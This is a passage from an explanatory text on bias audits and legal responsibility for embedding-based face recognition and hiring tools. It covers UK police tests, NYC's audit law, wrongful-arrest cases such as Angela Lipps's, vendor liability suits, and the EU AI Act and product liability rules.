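The calculation gets more complicated when rates differ between groups. NIST (2022) gives this approximation, which works when the result is small:

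FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ nⱼ

FPIRᵢ, the false positive identification rate for group i, is how often a search returns someone when the person searched for is from group i and isn't in the gallery. FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between groups i and j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery.

NIST's 2025 slides work through an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the gallery. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man:

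- Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2
- Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

If police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who weren't in the gallery, they would get false matches for about 180 of the women and 8 of the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. The formula also means that a group with more people in a police gallery will get more false matches, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

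Some search systems don't follow this formula. They may adjust scores according to the rest of the gallery, or compare a face with only some of the stored faces. A few keep the false positive rate fairly constant as the gallery grows. An auditor therefore has to test the search system itself, with a gallery like the one police use.

Police also often search without a minimum similarity score, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and a human has to reject them all.

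### Tests of UK police systems

UK police use the Police National Database to identify people after a crime from sources such as CCTV footage. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month. In the NPL's tests, the Cognitec algorithm in use found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting if that person was in the gallery.

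That figure doesn't cover searches for people who aren't in the gallery. The Morning Star reported that, at a lower setting, the share of these searches that returned a false candidate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was particularly high for Black women. Rates in police use could differ, since they may depend on the size and make-up of the gallery.

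The much vaguer Home Office summary says the algorithm is more likely to incorrectly include some groups in "a limited set of circumstances", but it doesn't give the rates or a cause.

The threshold seems to be part of the explanation. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the NPL's 2023 test of a different algorithm, used by the Metropolitan Police, found a statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. But a higher threshold returns fewer candidates. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

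The Home Office says it has bought a replacement that shows no significant demographic variation at some settings, and that trained staff check every candidate. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue.

Outsiders can't use an audit to hold an organisation to account if they don't know the results. The Home Office commissioned independent testing of facial recognition technology in winter 2023. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

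### Has New York City's audit law worked?

New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to make bias audits of hiring tools routine. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. The difference suggests that the city's low count reflected weak checking more than compliance by companies. One company could account for several instances, so the count doesn't show that over half of the companies broke the law.

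The Comptroller's review also explains some of the failure. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, few proactive checks and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

More basically, the city struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool that the law covers. Applicants often can't tell which, so they are unlikely to complain.

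Even with full compliance, readers couldn't tell from the published selection rates whether the encoder, the threshold or the mix of applicants caused a gap.

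## Who answers for the harm: developer, deployer or user?

Several parties usually contribute to a decision based on embeddings, so auditors who can't tell whether the encoder or the threshold caused a gap also can't tell which company should fix it or pay for it. "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame, who owes compensation, or who owes an explanation.

### One rejection, four questions

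Suppose résumé B's owner is a qualified welder, and the system rejected them because they wrote "GTAW" instead of "TIG welding".

- **Causing the harm.** The encoder supplier trained an encoder that treats the two terms as different. The product developer didn't test trade terms, the employer set the threshold at 0.9, and the recruiter looked only at people who passed. A change by any one of them might have saved the application.
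- **Being to blame.** This requires someone who knew about the problem, or should have known, and could reasonably have acted differently. The recruiter never saw B's résumé and may have had no idea.
- **Owing compensation.** The law can require this without blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product however careful it was.
- **Owing an account.** The employer may have to explain the rejection even if it was right.

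*Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines an accountable system as one where it is clear who is responsible for each part. This is useful but doesn't settle every case, because parts that each work as intended can do harm together. For example, ManpowerGroup's retrained encoder would have let almost everyone past a cut-off set for the old encoder, though neither the new encoder nor the cut-off was faulty by itself.

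### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do things for which nobody is responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must be able to know how it will behave and to change what it does.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manufacturer determines how it behaves, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over responsibility for the result.
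3. A learning machine gets its rules from data. Its manufacturer didn't write those rules and can't fully predict what they will produce, and neither can its operator.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's behaviour.
5. So nobody is responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up such machines, and concluded that it would have to deal with the gap.

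The third premise describes encoders well, since nobody at Google decided where the encoder should place a welder's résumé. The first is easier to dispute. A developer can't predict which two strangers a face encoder will confuse, but can measure how often it confuses strangers, and responsibility may require no more knowledge than that. Matthias was also particularly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Most encoders stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use.

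### Many hands, and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. Several people do have some control, but each can blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996.

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had limited control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the plant operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the pilots in the crash of Air France flight 447.

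Suppliers of face recognition encourage this with their terms and manuals. Clearview AI, a US company that sells face searches to police, attaches a disclaimer to its reports that they aren't admissible in court, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Telling police not to treat a match as evidence is good advice, but it makes the officer responsible for catching errors that are hard to see. The volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested mistook a fifth of the closest lookalikes for the same person.

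### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that autonomous machines instead create gaps in control, and that someone who uses a machine without being able to control it adequately can be indirectly responsible for what it does.

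According to this reply, Matthias's fourth step is correct but his fifth is not. A police force can't control which faces an encoder confuses, but it decides whether to buy the software, how to set it up, and what officers may do with a match.

The reply works best when the deployer knew about the risk or should have known. It is weaker if the defect was new and no reasonable test would have found it, or if everyone took sensible precautions and an innocent person still went to jail. Perhaps Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame in such a case, but the law can still require someone to compensate the person for losing their job or home.

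### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that her lawyer then produced bank records showing she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The case against her ended on Christmas Eve.

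The search took place in West Fargo, a neighbouring city whose police had bought Clearview AI's software. Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* lists a $1,000 payment to the company in 2020. Clearview supplies both the encoder and the gallery, which it built from photographs on public websites, so West Fargo accepted both when it chose the vendor. Press reports don't make clear what threshold applied, if any.

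According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), West Fargo's police searched for the faces on fake IDs that suspects had used. They shared the result with Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had included the bank's surveillance photographs. As Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out, the person using a fake ID isn't necessarily the person in its photograph. Even a perfect encoder could therefore have led the police to the wrong woman.

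Two police departments had the same match and treated it differently. West Fargo police, who were investigating a similar fraud, decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. In Fargo, a detective sought charges against Lipps, the state's attorney's office reviewed the case, and a court issued a warrant. According to FindLaw, Zibolski has said that the match wasn't the only evidence for the warrant, but he wouldn't discuss the rest.

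Afterwards, each party could point to another:

- West Fargo's police said that they hadn't sent prosecutors any charges against Lipps.
- Zibolski said that his department wouldn't have allowed the use of West Fargo's software, and called the case "a big training issue", as Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports.
- The mayor said that the warrant showed a court had found probable cause, according to KFGO.

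This is a clear case of the problem of many hands, but it hardly supports Matthias's argument. The people involved needed to check where Lipps had been, as her lawyer did with ordinary bank records, and they could have done that without predicting what the encoder would do.

Fargo's police quickly changed their rules. The department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), dated 25 March, treats a match only as a lead and bans arrests based solely on a match. Officers may no longer use other police agencies' systems. They must record how many leads a search produced and what else supports the identification, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. These rules address most of what went wrong. But the first mistake was sending the wrong image, and the rules say only that officers "should" submit every image of the suspect.

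Compensation has been slower. Lipps, who says she lost her home and car, sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski told reporters in March that there might be no disciplinary action because he had found no malicious or intentional conduct.

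### How a score turns into proof

Robert Dillon's lawsuit shows what can happen when officers do see a score, though his allegations in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, First Amended Complaint* (2026) haven't been tested at trial. After a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Florida, an officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at another agency ran a face search, apparently with those photographs, and reported that Dillon, who lived over 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features."

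A similarity score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. The score has no fixed relation to that probability, which also depends on the size of the gallery and whether the culprit is in it. Dillon alleges that the sergeant sent no warning about this and didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned.

The police then showed the restaurant's manager photographs of Dillon and five others, and the manager picked Dillon. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, while the police had chosen the other five because they resembled Dillon, so the manager's choice was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

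Suppose, hypothetically, that a match alone leaves a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) that the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect only one time in six, being picked raises the chance of guilt to about 30%. But if an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 60% of the time, being picked raises the chance only to about 10%, so the witness adds almost no evidence.

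The officer also had evidence that Dillon was not the culprit. The manager had called the culprit a regular customer, licence plate readers hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county, and Dillon had described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the warrant application.

Police can also receive matches through private companies. According to ACLU of Maryland (2026), a bank investigator told police that a response to a fraud alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software," the name of Kimberlee Williams. Maryland police later had her arrested in Oklahoma. Each time someone passes on a match, they may leave out a warning about its reliability.

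### When do police have to pay?

US law makes it quite possible that nobody pays. An officer has qualified immunity unless they violated a clearly established right. A city owes compensation only if the person suing shows that a policy, a custom or a failure to train caused the officer's mistake.

In a case against Hennepin County, Minnesota, Perryman pointed out that an employee had broken the county's rule against using face recognition to positively identify people. The court held that one incident didn't show a policy or custom, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2023). A good written policy can therefore protect a public body even when an employee breaks it.

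Suits against individual officers have had mixed results. In August 2025 a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit over her arrest in Detroit, but found it troubling that she had been arrested while eight months pregnant (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective proceed. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective immunity at this stage (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling should make it harder for other officers to argue that the law is unclear, though courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

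Police in Reno arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). The city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers.

In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, whom its police had jailed for 30 hours over stolen watches after facial recognition software misidentified him. The city also agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup.

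Software companies are largely absent from these cases, and neither Lipps nor Dillon sued the software's developer. Lipps sued Fargo and its detective. In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, Complaint* (2026), Dillon sued local police and the sheriff whose office runs Florida's shared face database, but the amended complaint no longer names that sheriff. This is roughly the pattern Elish describes, although the officers had far more control than a pilot has in a sudden emergency.

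### Which party could have prevented each failure?

One way to divide responsibility is to ask, for each failure, who could have known about it and had the power to stop it. If several parties qualify, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider" suggests choosing the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Applied to the failures covered so far, this gives:

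| Failure | Party best placed to prevent it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder gives one group more false matches, or lower scores for equal résumés | Encoder supplier | Test by group before release, publish the results, retrain |
| The encoder changes without warning | Encoder supplier | Number its versions and give notice |
| Nobody has tested a general-purpose encoder on the task | Product developer | Test it on real résumés or faces, including trade terms and negation |
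| The screen shows a score that looks like a probability | Product developer | Show the other candidates, and explain what the score means |
| The threshold doesn't suit the gallery or the encoder | Deployer | Choose it from error rates, and again after each update |
| The gallery or watchlist contains people who shouldn't be there | Deployer | Check who is added and remove old entries |
| Someone searches with a bad or irrelevant photograph | User | Check its quality and whom it shows |
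| A match arrives without its limits | The organisation that ran the search | Send the full candidate list and a warning |
| Someone treats a candidate as proof | User, and the deployer that trains them | Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the match |
| Nobody can reconstruct the decision | Product developer and deployer | Build in logging, and keep the logs |

The supplier of a general-purpose encoder is the hardest party to assign responsibility to. It may not know that a customer is using the encoder to rank welders, and it can't set each employer's threshold. But it is often the only party that can retrain the encoder, and a single test by the supplier can help every customer. Suppose 500 employers use products built on the same encoder, and a test for bias by name costs $20,000. If each employer runs its own test, they spend $10 million in total, whereas the supplier could run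 the test once and publish the results. Employers would still need to test their own thresholds and adverts.

A reasonable division would hold the encoder's supplier responsible for what it can measure without knowing how the encoder will be used, and the product developer responsible for choosing that encoder for the job. A supplier that advertises its encoder for hiring has less excuse for not testing it on résumés.

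### Can a vendor act for the employer?

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023.

US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only applies the filter its user chooses. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40.

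On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the lawsuit against Workday (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She held that California law could apply even to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment. A claim about Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs hadn't added it through the correct procedure.

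Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and that they look only at job qualifications. The ruling doesn't settle the facts. The point about qualifications is a weak answer to the proxy claim, because an employment gap is part of an applicant's work history and can still reveal an illness. Whether the tools make decisions may depend on what recruiters do with the results, much as it did for SCHUFA's credit scores.

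The agent theory would probably not apply to an encoder supplier. An employer may delegate screening to the company that ranks its applicants, but a supplier that only turns text into vectors doesn't recommend anyone. California made the theory easier to use in October 2025, when new rules defined an employer's agents to include companies that use automated systems to screen applicants for it. Those rules also require employers to keep data from such systems for four years.

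### Is a match score a consumer report?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik took a different approach when they sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. Eightfold gives employers a "Match Score" for each applicant. The plaintiffs argue that this score is a consumer report, and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency.

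If the plaintiffs are right, employers would have to tell applicants about the score, get their permission, and pause before using it to reject someone. Eightfold would need procedures for ensuring accuracy and handling disputes. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides. The law already covers reports that contain opinions, and sometimes ones that make predictions, so a score isn't exempt just because software produced it. But a court might see the system as an internal tool if the data come mostly from the employer or the system works as part of the employer's own decision process. The plaintiffs also cite a 2024 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular that treated some hiring scores as consumer reports, but the bureau withdrew it in 2025, which weakens that support.

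Much depends on where the data came from. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of online activity, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold replied in its April motion to dismiss that its software is for employers' internal use and analyses information that people provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). At the end of April the case was still in its early stages in federal court.

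A win for the plaintiffs would be expensive for vendors. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations without proof of financial loss, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. A win might be less useful to applicants who want to challenge the score itself. They could correct a wrong job title, but if the data are right and the software did compute 0.6, it isn't clear what they could dispute.

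Both cases matter to developers of embedding-based products, whatever kind of model Workday and Eightfold use, because the legal arguments concern who supplies a score and how employers use it.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The manufacturer of a defective component, which could include an encoder supplier, can also be liable unless the defect lies in the design of the product around the component. A claimant can recover the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves, so the claimant largely avoids the problem of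 many hands.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
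- If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity and add that claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Both points apply directly to embedding-based models.

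The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of personal data files. It doesn't compensate for lost wages, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. A rejected applicant would usually get nothing, and someone in Lipps's position would need a medical diagnosis. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims more generally, but withdrew it in 2025.

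### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer. For high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing, most of these duties now start in December 2027.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and bias | Manage risks, check the training data, test accuracy | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
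| Human review | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to overrule it |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Monitor the system and correct it | Report serious risks and stop using the system |

A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. A company that, like ManpowerGroup, retrains an open encoder and uses the result itself could easily be both provider and deployer.

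The encoder supplier's duties are less clear. Its contract with the provider must normally set out the information and technical access the provider needs, but free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them for product developers since August 2025. However, under the Commission's guidelines, whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on whether it can generate text, speech, images or video, so an encoder that outputs only vectors may not qualify. A developer that downloads a free encoder could then be responsible for its flaws without any right to information about them.

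The Act also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search run after the event. This wouldn't have settled Dillon's case, because the officer could have pointed to the manager's identification. A rule like Detroit's is better because it also bars police from relying solely on a match followed by a lineup.

Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the fines don't go to the person harmed.

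### Should an unexplained decision shift the burden of proof?

A person who sues normally has to prove their case. When a decision came from an embedding-based model, the deployer and developer usually hold the evidence, so some people argue that a company that can't explain a decision should have to prove it was lawful.

EU equality law has good precedent for easing the burden of proof when decisions are opaque. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), an employer's pay system was so opaque that women couldn't tell why they earned less. The Court of Justice held that if women could show they earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system wasn't discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information could count as one sign of discrimination. US federal law eases the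 burden less. People who challenge a hiring process for its unequal results normally have to identify the practice responsible, but if the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, they can challenge it as a whole. An applicant therefore might not need to show whether the encoder or the threshold was at fault.

Shifting the burden of proof to the defendant also gives companies a reason to keep records. They have little reason to keep logs if missing logs would help their defense. A deployer that would lose for lack of evidence will also insist that its suppliers provide it.

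The main argument against compensating people for every unexplained decision is that such a decision isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose software rejects 1,000 job applicants without explanation, 50 of them unlawfully. If all 1,000 were compensated, 950 payments would go to people with no valid claim. Human recruiters often can't explain their choices accurately either, so a rule aimed only at software might push employers towards human decisions that are harder to audit. A small employer may also be unable to get the evidence it needs from a large software supplier.

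A rule that asked only for an explanation would also be easy to satisfy with a convincing but false one.

It seems best to shift the burden of proof only after the claimant has produced some evidence, such as a gap in selection rates or a result that changes when someone alters a name. Suppose 40 of the 50 people with valid claims could produce such evidence, and so could 95 of the other 950 by chance. About 30% of those 135 cases would be valid, which is too low a share to justify automatic compensation but high enough to require an answer. The employer could answer by replaying the decision with the disputed detail changed and showing that the result stays the same. An employer that had kept the necessary records could do this with little effort, and would win most of the 95 cases in which it had done nothing wrong.
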